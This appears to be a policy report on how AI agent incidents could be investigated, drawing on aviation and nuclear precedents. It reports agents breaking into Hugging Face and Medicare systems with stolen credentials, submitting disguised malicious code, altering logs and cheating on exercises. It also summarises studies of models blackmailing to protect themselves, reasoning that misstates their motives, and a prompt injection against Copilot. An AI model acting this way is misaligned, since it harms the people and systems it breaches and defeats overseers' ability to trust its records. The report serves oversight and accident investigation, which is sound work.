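| IATA, March 2026 | 2019–2023 | 63% of 203 |
| Flight Safety Foundation, February 2026 | 2020–2024 | About 58%; about 41% for fatal accidents |
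| ICAO | 2018–2022 | 45% (96 of 214) |

The share for 2018–2023 rose from 48 to 57 percent as the trade body kept counting, which suggests that some of the missing reports were only late. The 63 percent figure leaves out 2018 and comes from a later count, so it does not prove that investigators have become faster. All these figures also make the system look better than it is, because they count a report that took four years as complete. Most of the 96 reports in ICAO's count came within three years of the accident, but many of those would have missed the 12-month target.

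Investigations of fatal accidents have a worse record, even though these are the accidents other airlines most need to learn from. This may be partly because they are harder to investigate and governments have more to fear from the findings. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told Reuters that countries usually blame a shortage of qualified staff, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have brought the aircraft down on purpose. China has still not published a final report on a China Eastern airliner that crashed in March 2022. Some investigators also answer to the transport ministry, the justice ministry or the aviation regulator, which gives their superiors a reason to delay an embarrassing report.

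The Air India crash in Ahmedabad, which killed 260 people on 12 June 2025, shows how much can depend on the preliminary report when the final one is late. India's investigators published their preliminary report a month after the accident. They found that both engines had lost power because their fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position just after takeoff. One pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. Two days after the report, India's aviation regulator ordered airlines to inspect the locks on such switches. But the report did not explain how the switches had moved, and the public has been arguing about the pilots ever since. The investigators issued a statement on the first anniversary of the crash, but as of November 2026 they had not set a date for the final report.

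ACVFFI, which represents victims' families, says preliminary reports are no substitute for final ones because they do not analyse the systemic failures behind an accident. It wants ICAO to insist that countries produce final reports too. IATA, the airlines' trade body, agrees that a final report is needed but also defends the preliminary one. It argues that the public learns from it what investigators know, what they are examining and what they have ruled out, at a time when speculation is at its worst.

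Aviation has had these international rules since 1951, and it also has flight recorders, trained investigators and manufacturers that want to sell aircraft everywhere. If countries still fail to finish so many inquiries, an AI board should expect to miss some of its deadlines too, so its preliminary reports would have to be useful without the final ones.

### Which findings arrived in time

| Case | Event | First response | First published findings | Final findings |
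|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank | 21–22 October 1904 | Russia agrees to investigate, by 1 November | None before the final report | 26 February 1905 |
| Mukden | 18 September 1931 | League Council notes Japan's promise to withdraw, 30 September | End of April 1932 | October 1932 |
| Lion Air 610 | 29 October 2018 | FAA orders new instructions for pilots, 7 November | 28 November 2018 | 25 October 2019 |
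| Ethiopian 302 | 10 March 2019 | Regulators ground the aircraft, from 11 March | 4 April 2019 | December 2022 |
| Washington collision | 29 January 2025 | FAA restricts helicopters, 31 January | 11 March 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

In each of these cases, officials made their first response before investigators had published anything. They relied on whatever facts were at hand, such as tracking data or the resemblance to an earlier crash. Investigators can still help at this stage by passing on what they learn before publishing a report, as the Indonesians did with the faulty sensor. When a UPS cargo plane lost an engine on takeoff from Louisville on 4 November 2025, NTSB investigators on the scene quickly confirmed that the engine had come off together with the structure attaching it to the wing. The FAA grounded that type of aircraft within four days, and the NTSB published its preliminary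 report later that month.

Preliminary reports and urgent recommendations came after the first restrictions, but in time for decisions about whether to keep, change or lift them. They worked best in Washington, where the FAA had already stopped most of the dangerous flights and the board told it which part of the route to close for good. They failed after the Lion Air crash because the first response had been advice to pilots and the FAA saw no need to go further. Early findings are therefore more likely to be useful if a restriction is already in place and someone has to justify ending it.

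Final reports mostly informed changes that take years anyway, such as new equipment, training and rules. Indonesia's final report on the MAX also came in time for regulators' decision to let the aircraft fly again, but only because they had kept it grounded for 20 months, a wait that few AI developers would accept.

The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face took 44 days to report, about as long as the 41 days the NTSB took for its preliminary report on the Washington collision. The FAA kept helicopters away from the airport while it waited for the NTSB, then made the restriction permanent on the board's advice. By contrast, OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after the researchers published, and nobody outside the company had the authority to ask whether the findings supported that decision.

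Even a preliminary report will come too late if the harm is complete within days or if one side can use the wait to make its gains permanent, as Japan did in Manchuria. The same would apply if an AI agent copied a model's weights to an outside computer. In such cases, the useful facts are those someone collected beforehand. The FAA's records of close calls could have supported an urgent recommendation years before the collision if an independent investigator had been reviewing them. The NTSB has the authority to study nonfatal incidents. An AI board would need the same authority, and enough staff to use it, to catch something like the agents' takeover of OpenAI's software store in June 2026 before it led to a break-in elsewhere.

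## Can the causes of an AI incident be established?

A timely preliminary report helps only if it is right about what happened. After the first 737 MAX crash, investigators could identify a faulty sensor, but an AI model has no comparable part to inspect.

Investigators may want to know what an agent did, why it did so in that setting, or what in its training made it likely to act that way. They can usually work out what it did if the records survive. They can often learn why the setting mattered by rerunning the model many times. Tracing the tendency to training is much harder, and neither the outside report on the Hugging Face attack nor Anthropic's study of its incidents did so.

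### What counts as evidence

Most inquiries will start with the transcript. Investigators can check it against tool and network logs, because other machines write those logs. If an agent's transcript includes a download from a website, the website's server should have a record of the request.

Investigators also need the exact version of the model and its settings, including the one that controls how random its word choices are. They need the agent's instructions and a list of its permissions. Evidence about training includes the data the model learned from and the reward signals, which are the scores it received in reinforcement learning.

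Finally, an agent runs because somebody launched it. Approvals, warnings and messages between engineers can show who knew of a danger and who switched off a safeguard.

### A framework for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, August 2025) adapts methods for studying human error into a scheme for organising this evidence. One such method, used in aviation, traces a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. The scheme sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three categories.

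System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it works. They include its training data, the feedback it received, its training methods, its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools), and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation). In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

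Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular job, including how the user described the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could reach. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing what to do or carrying out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think like people.

Suppose a travel company asks an AI agent to cancel duplicate bookings before a conference. The agent cancels 40 genuine bookings because it mistakes several delegates with the same surname for one person.

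| Category | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training rewarded speed, and the scaffolding let the agent cancel bookings without confirmation | Training records; the scaffolding's code and change log |
| Contextual factor | The instruction did not define "duplicate", and the booking tool displayed only surnames and dates | The user's request; the tool's output and documentation |
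| Cognitive error | The agent assumed that one surname meant one person and did not open the full records | The transcript, including any written reasoning |

All three explanations may be true at once, and each suggests a different fix. The travel company could display full names the same day, but the developer would need much longer to change how it trains the model.

Investigators can use the framework to form hypotheses, but outsiders rarely have the records needed to test them. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant reveal confidential data, a flaw Microsoft then fixed. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest causes in all three categories, but they could not tell whether the assistant had misidentified the hidden text as a user's request or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway.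 They would have needed the logs, the model's written reasoning and the details of Microsoft's defences to find out.

They therefore ask developers to include some information in every incident report, such as the exact model version, the tools involved and a redacted log. Developers would keep more sensitive material for investigators who request it, including complete inputs and outputs, training documentation, and a log of changes to the model and its scaffolding. For severe incidents, developers would also give investigators secure access to the model.

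### What the agent did

Investigators reconstruct an agent's actions by putting the transcript and logs in order, comparing them and looking for gaps. This might take an afternoon in the travel agent case. Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face took about $400,000 worth of computing, and the researchers still had to work around defects in the evidence.

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues developed a way to estimate when each action happened and checked it against exact times that OpenAI recovered for 20 actions. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased it. Some agents had communicated through outside services that the copy of the main message board did not cover. The agents had also altered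 some of the records.

The reconstruction is still fairly convincing, because separate records agree. In the transcripts, the remaining agents lose their access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it locked them out. The researchers also matched nearly all of a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. A gap of a few percent is unlikely to change the main sequence of events. It matters more for claims that something never happened, such as the finding that no agent tried to warn a human, because a single missing transcript could contradict them.

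Reconstruction can prove the order of events and what information an agent had when it acted. It can also show what reason the agent wrote down, but not whether that reason affected what the agent did.

### Whether to believe the agent's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is some of the most useful evidence in an AI inquiry. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language to do hard tasks. A long and difficult attack should therefore leave a good deal of reasoning for investigators to read, provided the developer keeps it.

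But a model can write down a reason that has little to do with its behaviour. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. Some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". At each sentence of the reasoning, the researchers had the model continue 100 times, and they compared continuations that contained that sentence's idea with those that left it out.

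Removing the model's sentences about survival had almost no effect on whether it went on to blackmail. Sentences in which it formed a plan had more effect. Someone who read only one transcript would probably have wrongly named self-preservation as the motive.

Models can leave out real influences too. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. The model often chose that answer without mentioning the hint, which had gradually biased its reasoning.

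This affects how confident readers can be in the Hugging Face findings. The agents said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked, which fits their actions, since they could already calculate the flags. They also said they joined in because the research would help other agents, but the evidence for this is weaker, because training to collaborate or simple imitation could have produced the same behaviour.

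### Why one rerun settles little

To find out why an agent acted as it did, investigators can change one condition and run the agent again. They could give the travel agent full names instead of surnames and see whether it still cancelled the wrong bookings. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a model that chooses its words partly by chance can act differently under identical conditions.

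If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that misbehaves in 30 percent of its runs will therefore have a clean rerun 70 percent of the time, even if nobody has fixed anything. If it misbehaves in 10 percent of its runs, the chance of 30 clean runs in a row is only about 4 percent, so 30 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 10 percent. For a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, investigators would need about 3,000 clean runs to be equally confident that the rate had fallen.

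Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how misleading an uncontrolled rerun can be. They collected 62 failures by AI agents handling refunds, product recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. The simulation let them restore the shop's exact state before any step. They replaced one of the agent's actions, let the agent continue five times, and compared the results with five placebo runs that continued from its original action.

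As a placebo, the researchers restarted agents at a random step and changed nothing. The agents still succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, even though the researchers had chosen failures that agents tended to repeat. Without this comparison, an investigator could easily have credited a useless correction with the success.

The same experiment shows that a successful repair does not necessarily identify a single cause. One agent was compensating a customer for late deliveries and failed to send her a complete email. When the researchers corrected the email, the agent finished the job in at least four of five continuations, compared with one in five without the correction. But having the agent look up a particular order, nine steps before the email, also worked in three of five, so an investigator could reasonably recommend either change.

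### The cost of repeated runs

Controlled experiments are cheap when the AI's answers are short. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in AI models and investigates it automatically. For each case, it edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and typically collects 30 responses to each version. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

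In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma model misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and minimum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error to one in 30 responses. This is good evidence, obtained without looking inside the model, that the names caused most of the errors.

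Long agent runs cost more. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Karvonen and colleagues quote a price of $25 per million tokens written for Claude Opus, so a run that wrote ten million tokens would cost $250. Thirty runs under each of ten conditions would cost $75,000, plus the cost of the tokens the agent read. A frontier developer or a national board could easily afford that.

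Recreating the conditions of an incident may be harder than paying for the runs. Canale and Soulis could reset their simulated shop exactly, but nobody can return Hugging Face's servers and the public internet to their state on the morning of 11 July, when hundreds of other agents were halfway through their work. Investigators would have to build a replica, and a model might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

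Investigators also need access to the model. Because OpenAI had locked away its research model, Wijk and colleagues had to rely on transcripts when they concluded that impossible exercises had pushed agents towards cheating. A direct test would have been to give the same model only solvable exercises and measure how often it still cheated. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but it prevented that test for as long as nobody could use the model, even under secure conditions.

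Tools that examine a model's internal workings do not yet fill this gap. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three such tools would help another AI model predict how a change to the prompt would affect the examined model's behaviour. None helped more than the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them.

### What in training produced the tendency

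Investigators can run a model repeatedly to prove that impossible exercises make it cheat more often, but these runs cannot explain why training produced a model that responds to such exercises by breaking into another company. Investigators need to know why to judge whether the developer's next model will have the same tendency.

The most direct method is METR's ablation test. A developer could train the model again without certain exercises to show whether those exercises contributed to the behaviour.

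Few investigators could afford to repeat a training run that used $100 million of computing power, the threshold in Lieu's shutdown bill, just to test one idea. Developers could spend less by restarting from a late saved copy and repeating only the last stage. They could also experiment on a smaller model, but it might not show the dangerous behaviour. Training also involves chance, so one retrained model, like one rerun, is weak evidence.

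Causes in training can also combine. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues point out that the reason was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Testing the changes one at a time could have shown no problem with any of them. Two sets of training exercises can also teach the same bad habit, so that removing either one changes little. A developer would have to train 1,024 versions of the model to test every combination of ten suspected causes.

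Searching the training records takes much less work than retraining the model to test a suspected cause. If investigators found that cheating had often earned high scores, they would have a plausible cause and a reason to run an ablation on that part of the training. The search alone would not show that the rewards had changed the model's behaviour, but a developer could reasonably stop rewarding cheating without waiting for proof.

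### AI models as investigators

Large incidents also produce more text than people can read. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed teams of other agents and wrote well over a thousand pages. The researchers say that without the agents, the work would have taken far longer than they had. But they also say the agents were often unreliable and had much worse judgment than human researchers.

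Some of the errors were basic. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI agent to check the analysis, it suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol might have exaggerated the problem, since the other attacking agents had approved the plan.

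GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They checked excerpts by hand where they could, though the excerpts were often hard to understand without the surrounding text. An investigator could reduce the risk of lying by using another developer's model, if the company under investigation allowed its transcripts to be shared externally, but that model would still make ordinary mistakes.

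Canale and Soulis provide some measure of those mistakes. They asked 13 leading models to find the decisive error in each failed run and correct it with one action. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the agents' success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, but its lead over the other models was too small to be reliable. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Luna the same cases twice, it chose the same step only 74 percent of the time.

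Agreement between models is also an unreliable check. GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most popular step more often than any rival did, but it ranked eighth in actual repairs. The work is a recent preprint by two researchers who list no institution, and its agents were small models in a simulated shop, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real break-in. Still, it suggests that investigators should treat an AI model's diagnosis as a lead and test it by experiment.

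### AI compared with crash investigation

A pessimist could conclude that an AI investigation board would never match the NTSB. A broken fan blade looks the same to Boeing's engineers and to the pilots' union, but an agent's written reasoning may be irrelevant to what it did, and the software that summarises that reasoning may be wrong. If the cause lies in training, the decisive experiment may cost more than the board's annual budget.

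AI investigators can copy the model exactly and run the copy in a similar situation thousands of times, and can change one instruction at a time. The developer, the victim and an outside laboratory can all repeat the same test. Crash investigators cannot fly Lion Air 610 again with a working sensor to see whether the crew lands safely. If the developer has kept the model's reasoning, AI investigators also have far more detail about what happened before each action than a cockpit recording can give.

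The advantages are greatest for questions about the setting, which also matter most in the first weeks. An official deciding whether agents may use the internet again needs to know what they did and which conditions made it more likely. Investigators could establish both in weeks if they had the model and good records. They could recommend removing impossible exercises, for example, without knowing how training had produced the tendency to cheat. But until they knew that, they could not promise that the next model would behave better, so someone would have to test it.

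### Which records to keep

Investigators would lose most of these advantages if the records or the model disappeared. OpenAI had erased the agents' earlier messages before the attack, and it did not copy the later message board until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

Developers keep some records for only a limited time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some approved business customers opt out of storage, which could make it impossible to fully investigate an incident at one of those customers. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep full logs for an initial period and extend it when an inquiry needs more time. They also suggest longer storage for riskier work, such as agents that handle money.

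The incidents of 2026 indicate how long that initial period should be. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took seven months to find its fourth incident. If the companies had deleted the records of those runs after 30 days, the evidence in both cases would have been gone before anyone looked for it. Keeping the records for at least a year would have preserved the evidence in both cases, with months to spare. Storage on this scale is evidently possible, since Anthropic still had hundreds of millions of transcripts to search.

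Neither Ezell and colleagues nor Sidhu and colleagues propose a fixed minimum. The periods below are long enough to cover the delays seen in 2026 and later questions about training.

| Record | Who should keep it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, instructions and permissions of agents with internet access or other risky tools | The developer, or the company that uses the agent | At least one year |
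| Tool, server and network logs | Whoever runs the tool or network, including the victim | At least one year |
| The exact model, its settings and its scaffolding | The developer, with secure access for investigators | At least one year after its last use |
| Training data, reward signals and saved copies from training | The developer | As long as the model or any successor built on it is in use |
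| Approvals, risk assessments and warnings from staff | The developer and the company that uses the agent | As long as the related model records |

After a serious incident, everyone listed in the table should keep everything relevant until the inquiry closes, even if the normal retention period ends sooner. The developer should make the copies before it repairs or replaces the affected systems, unless waiting would let the harm continue. A dangerous model can stay encrypted and offline in the meantime, as long as investigators can run it in a sealed environment.

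Storing logs for a long time puts privacy at risk. Sidhu and colleagues warn that detailed logs can expose users, and that people can sometimes be identified even from anonymised data. They recommend that companies collect only the data they need and record who has access to it. A developer could reasonably delete ordinary customers' conversations much sooner than records of its own tests, because test records usually involve no customers, although they may contain data that agents took from outsiders.

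Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to store logs in a form that reveals any unauthorised change. One way is to calculate a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs and give it to an outside body, which would not need to see the logs themselves. Investigators could later check the logs against the fingerprints. Fingerprints cannot show that a record was false when the system wrote it, so developers also need to keep a second log on machines that the agents cannot reach.

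## Can rival governments and companies act on one account of an incident?

When an AI incident crosses a border, investigators may need records held in a country that has no duty to share them. After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, Australian officials had the server, while OpenAI had the transcript. Aviation and nuclear power have faced similar problems for decades, and even governments that distrust each other have signed treaties covering these fields.

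### How countries share an air accident inquiry

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets out in advance which country leads an accident investigation. The country where the aircraft crashed leads it, though it may delegate all or part of it to another country. If the aircraft crashed in international waters, the country that registered it leads.

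After an air crash, the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, may each send an accredited representative, who usually brings advisers from the companies involved. Indonesia led the investigation of the Lion Air crash, and the NTSB took part because Boeing designs and builds the 737 in the United States. Representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and see all the relevant evidence. In return, they must give the lead investigators any relevant information they hold, and they may not release findings without permission. A country involved only because its citizens died has weaker rights. It may send an expert to visit the scene and receive the facts approved for publication.

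Before publishing, the lead country sends a draft of the final report to the other participants, who normally have 60 days to comment. The lead country must then either amend the report or, if they wish, attach their comments. A government can therefore put its disagreement on record without blocking the report.

The second 737 MAX crash tested these rules. Ethiopia led the investigation but sent the flight recorders to a French government laboratory, not an American one. Ethiopia and the NTSB agreed on the MCAS software's role but not on why the sensor had failed. Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. The NTSB published its objections itself after complaining that Ethiopia had not included the current version. By then Boeing had changed the software, and regulators had approved the change without needing an agreed explanation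 for the sensor failure.

### Early notification of a nuclear accident

The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government admitted to an accident that evening. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States, China and Russia have joined.

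The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The country concerned must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then share the information it has on matters such as the suspected cause, the size of the release, the weather and its protective measures, and keep other countries up to date.

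Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the country that had the accident decides whether the release is serious enough to report. The convention sets no deadline in hours, gives foreign inspectors no right to enter the plant and imposes no penalty for failing to report. It does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. European agencies traced it to the southern Urals region, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible and no country reported an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

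Europeans at least had their own measurements. A hospital whose computers are hacked may be able to trace the traffic to a data centre, but its logs will probably not identify the model or show whether a person told it to attack.

### The US–China incident channel

President Trump and President Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which mention a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The American statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement uses "AI".

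The statements do not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger might be an agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds differ enough that the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's but probably not Chan's.

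Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it could only share incidents it knew about. The American side of the channel would depend on the patchy state and federal rules already described, at least until Congress passes a better law.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

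Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or had carried an alert.

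A channel without a definition or staff is still of some use, because officials who have met can telephone each other. But it carries only what the sender chooses to reveal. Neither side has promised to let the other check an alert, let alone investigate jointly.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can compel evidence from a foreign developer that sells its models in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company that ignores a request, misleads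 the Commission or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests in late August, to the makers of the most advanced models among others. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the office documents about the summer's break-ins, but the office found them insufficient.

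On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents to her officials as the law requires, but that the officials still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

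In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The companies could challenge the Commission's authority by citing the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who argued that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, which he said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. No court has ruled on either argument.

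The Commission is also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It could use them to check a developer's explanation by experiment. But it is an enforcement agency, so a developer answering its questions has the same reasons for caution as one answering the FTC. Washington may also distrust its findings, since Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

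### Security institutes and developers

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed an international network of these institutes in 2024. The institutes have run joint tests, and the British and American ones worked together to examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Their staff have many of the skills an investigator needs. But the institutes work largely by agreement with developers, and China is not a member of the network.

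Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, so direct rivals can sometimes examine each other's products. But both companies had agreed to the tests beforehand, and the tests were not a response to an incident.

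| | Who can start an inquiry | Who can see the evidence | Who receives the findings | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Nobody; it is for alerts | Each government, as far as the other chooses | The other government | None reported |
| European Commission | The Commission, sometimes after a complaint or a warning from its scientific panel | Its staff and the experts it appoints | The Commission and the company; the public if it publishes a decision | Several rounds of questions since August 2026; no model evaluation announced |
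| Network of institutes | Nobody; members agree on joint tests | Institutes taking part, with the developer's consent | Those institutes; the public if they publish | Joint tests of models; no known incident inquiry |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody; members volunteer information | Members, as far as the sender chooses | Members | No public account of sharing about the 2026 break-ins |

### A hospital in a third country

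Suppose an American company trains a model and rents servers in the Netherlands to run it. A customer asks an agent to find missing delivery records. The agent breaks into the network of a hospital in São Paulo and corrupts its database of blood tests. Surgeons postpone operations for two days, and a patient dies.

If Annex 13 covered AI, Brazil would lead the investigation. The United States would send a representative as the country of design, with the developer's engineers as advisers, and the Netherlands might send one as the country that hosted the model. Brazilian investigators would see the transcripts within days.

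Without such a rule, they start with the hospital's logs, which lead to a server in a Dutch data centre. All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, so Brazil can ask the Dutch authorities to have the server's records preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. But a formal request can take many months, and the convention exists for criminal cases. Its hacking offences require intent, and nobody intended a break-in here. Brazilian prosecutors might investigate a negligent killing instead, but the developer's engineers would then have good reason to say little.

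The European Commission could question the developer if the model is on sale in Europe. But the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the Commission could know the cause while investigators in Brazil were still waiting for the transcript.

Trade secrets would cause further delay. The developer might offer a summary and withhold the agent's raw reasoning, scaffolding and training records. The data centre's logs could also contain other customers' information, which its contracts and European privacy law protect.

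National security restrictions could keep some of the facts from being shared at all. If the agent had used a software flaw that an American intelligence agency was also exploiting, officials might classify the details. The Commerce Department could also bar foreign nationals from using the model, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June, and the Brazilians then couldn't rerun the agent to test their theory.

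Other developers may have the same fault, and competition law does not prevent the company from warning them. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. An agreement among competitors to postpone their next models until all had fixed the fault would be riskier, because regulators could treat it as a joint decision to restrict supply. They might object to Pachocki's proposal for a common limit on capability for the same reason. If a government ordered the delay, the companies would not have to agree on one.

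The case would be even harder if the developer were Chinese. Brazil is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing, so it might be the last to learn of an alert, even though the damaged hospital is there.

### An international investigator

An international body would help countries like Brazil most, because few governments could staff an AI investigation themselves. It could negotiate access with each developer once, before any accident, and it would belong to neither the United States nor China. Advocates of international AI institutions often cite the IAEA or ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, as models, although neither routinely investigates accidents. ICAO has investigated a few politically charged cases, with mixed results.

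In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing 269 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reported three months later without the flight recorders, which the Soviet Union had secretly recovered. Russia handed over the tapes after the Soviet Union collapsed, and ICAO completed a second report in 1993. ICAO was more successful in investigating a 2021 incident in which Belarus forced a Ryanair flight to land, citing a bomb threat, and arrested a journalist on board. A Belarusian air traffic controller who had left the country gave evidence, and in 2022 ICAO found that the threat was deliberately false and that senior Belarusian officials were responsible.

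Both cases suggest that an international investigator with the necessary evidence can reach a credible finding despite a government's objections, but that it may wait years for that evidence. An AI investigation body would need a right of access to evidence written into its founding treaty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports European interest in a global AI agreement, but Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

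### National bodies that work together

National investigators could cooperate without a world agency, as air accident investigators do under Annex 13. Each country would need to appoint an investigator and require companies to report incidents, ideally in a common format such as the OECD's. It would also need secure premises where foreign investigators could study transcripts and rerun a model without taking copies home. Countries that already cooperate through their AI security institutes could start without waiting for China or every other country to be ready.

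Aviation is good evidence for this approach because its investigations have let countries with opposed commercial interests share evidence and disagree openly about part of the explanation. But the result depends on the country leading the investigation, as the many missing final reports show. AI also lacks the commercial pressure that supports the aviation system. Boeing wants to sell aircraft almost everywhere, so it has reason to satisfy foreign investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they would lose little there by refusing to cooperate with a Chinese inquiry.

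### Findings that a rival rejects

Sceptics think a powerful country will reject any finding it dislikes, as Japan did with the Lytton report. A more recent example is Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which crashed in eastern Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. Ukraine let the Netherlands lead the investigation under Annex 13, and the Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that a Buk surface-to-air missile had destroyed the aircraft. Russia disputed the findings and still denies responsibility, even after ICAO's governing council held in 2025 that Russia had broken its obligations under the Chicago Convention.

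The United States and China may have even more at stake in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as the relationship can support.

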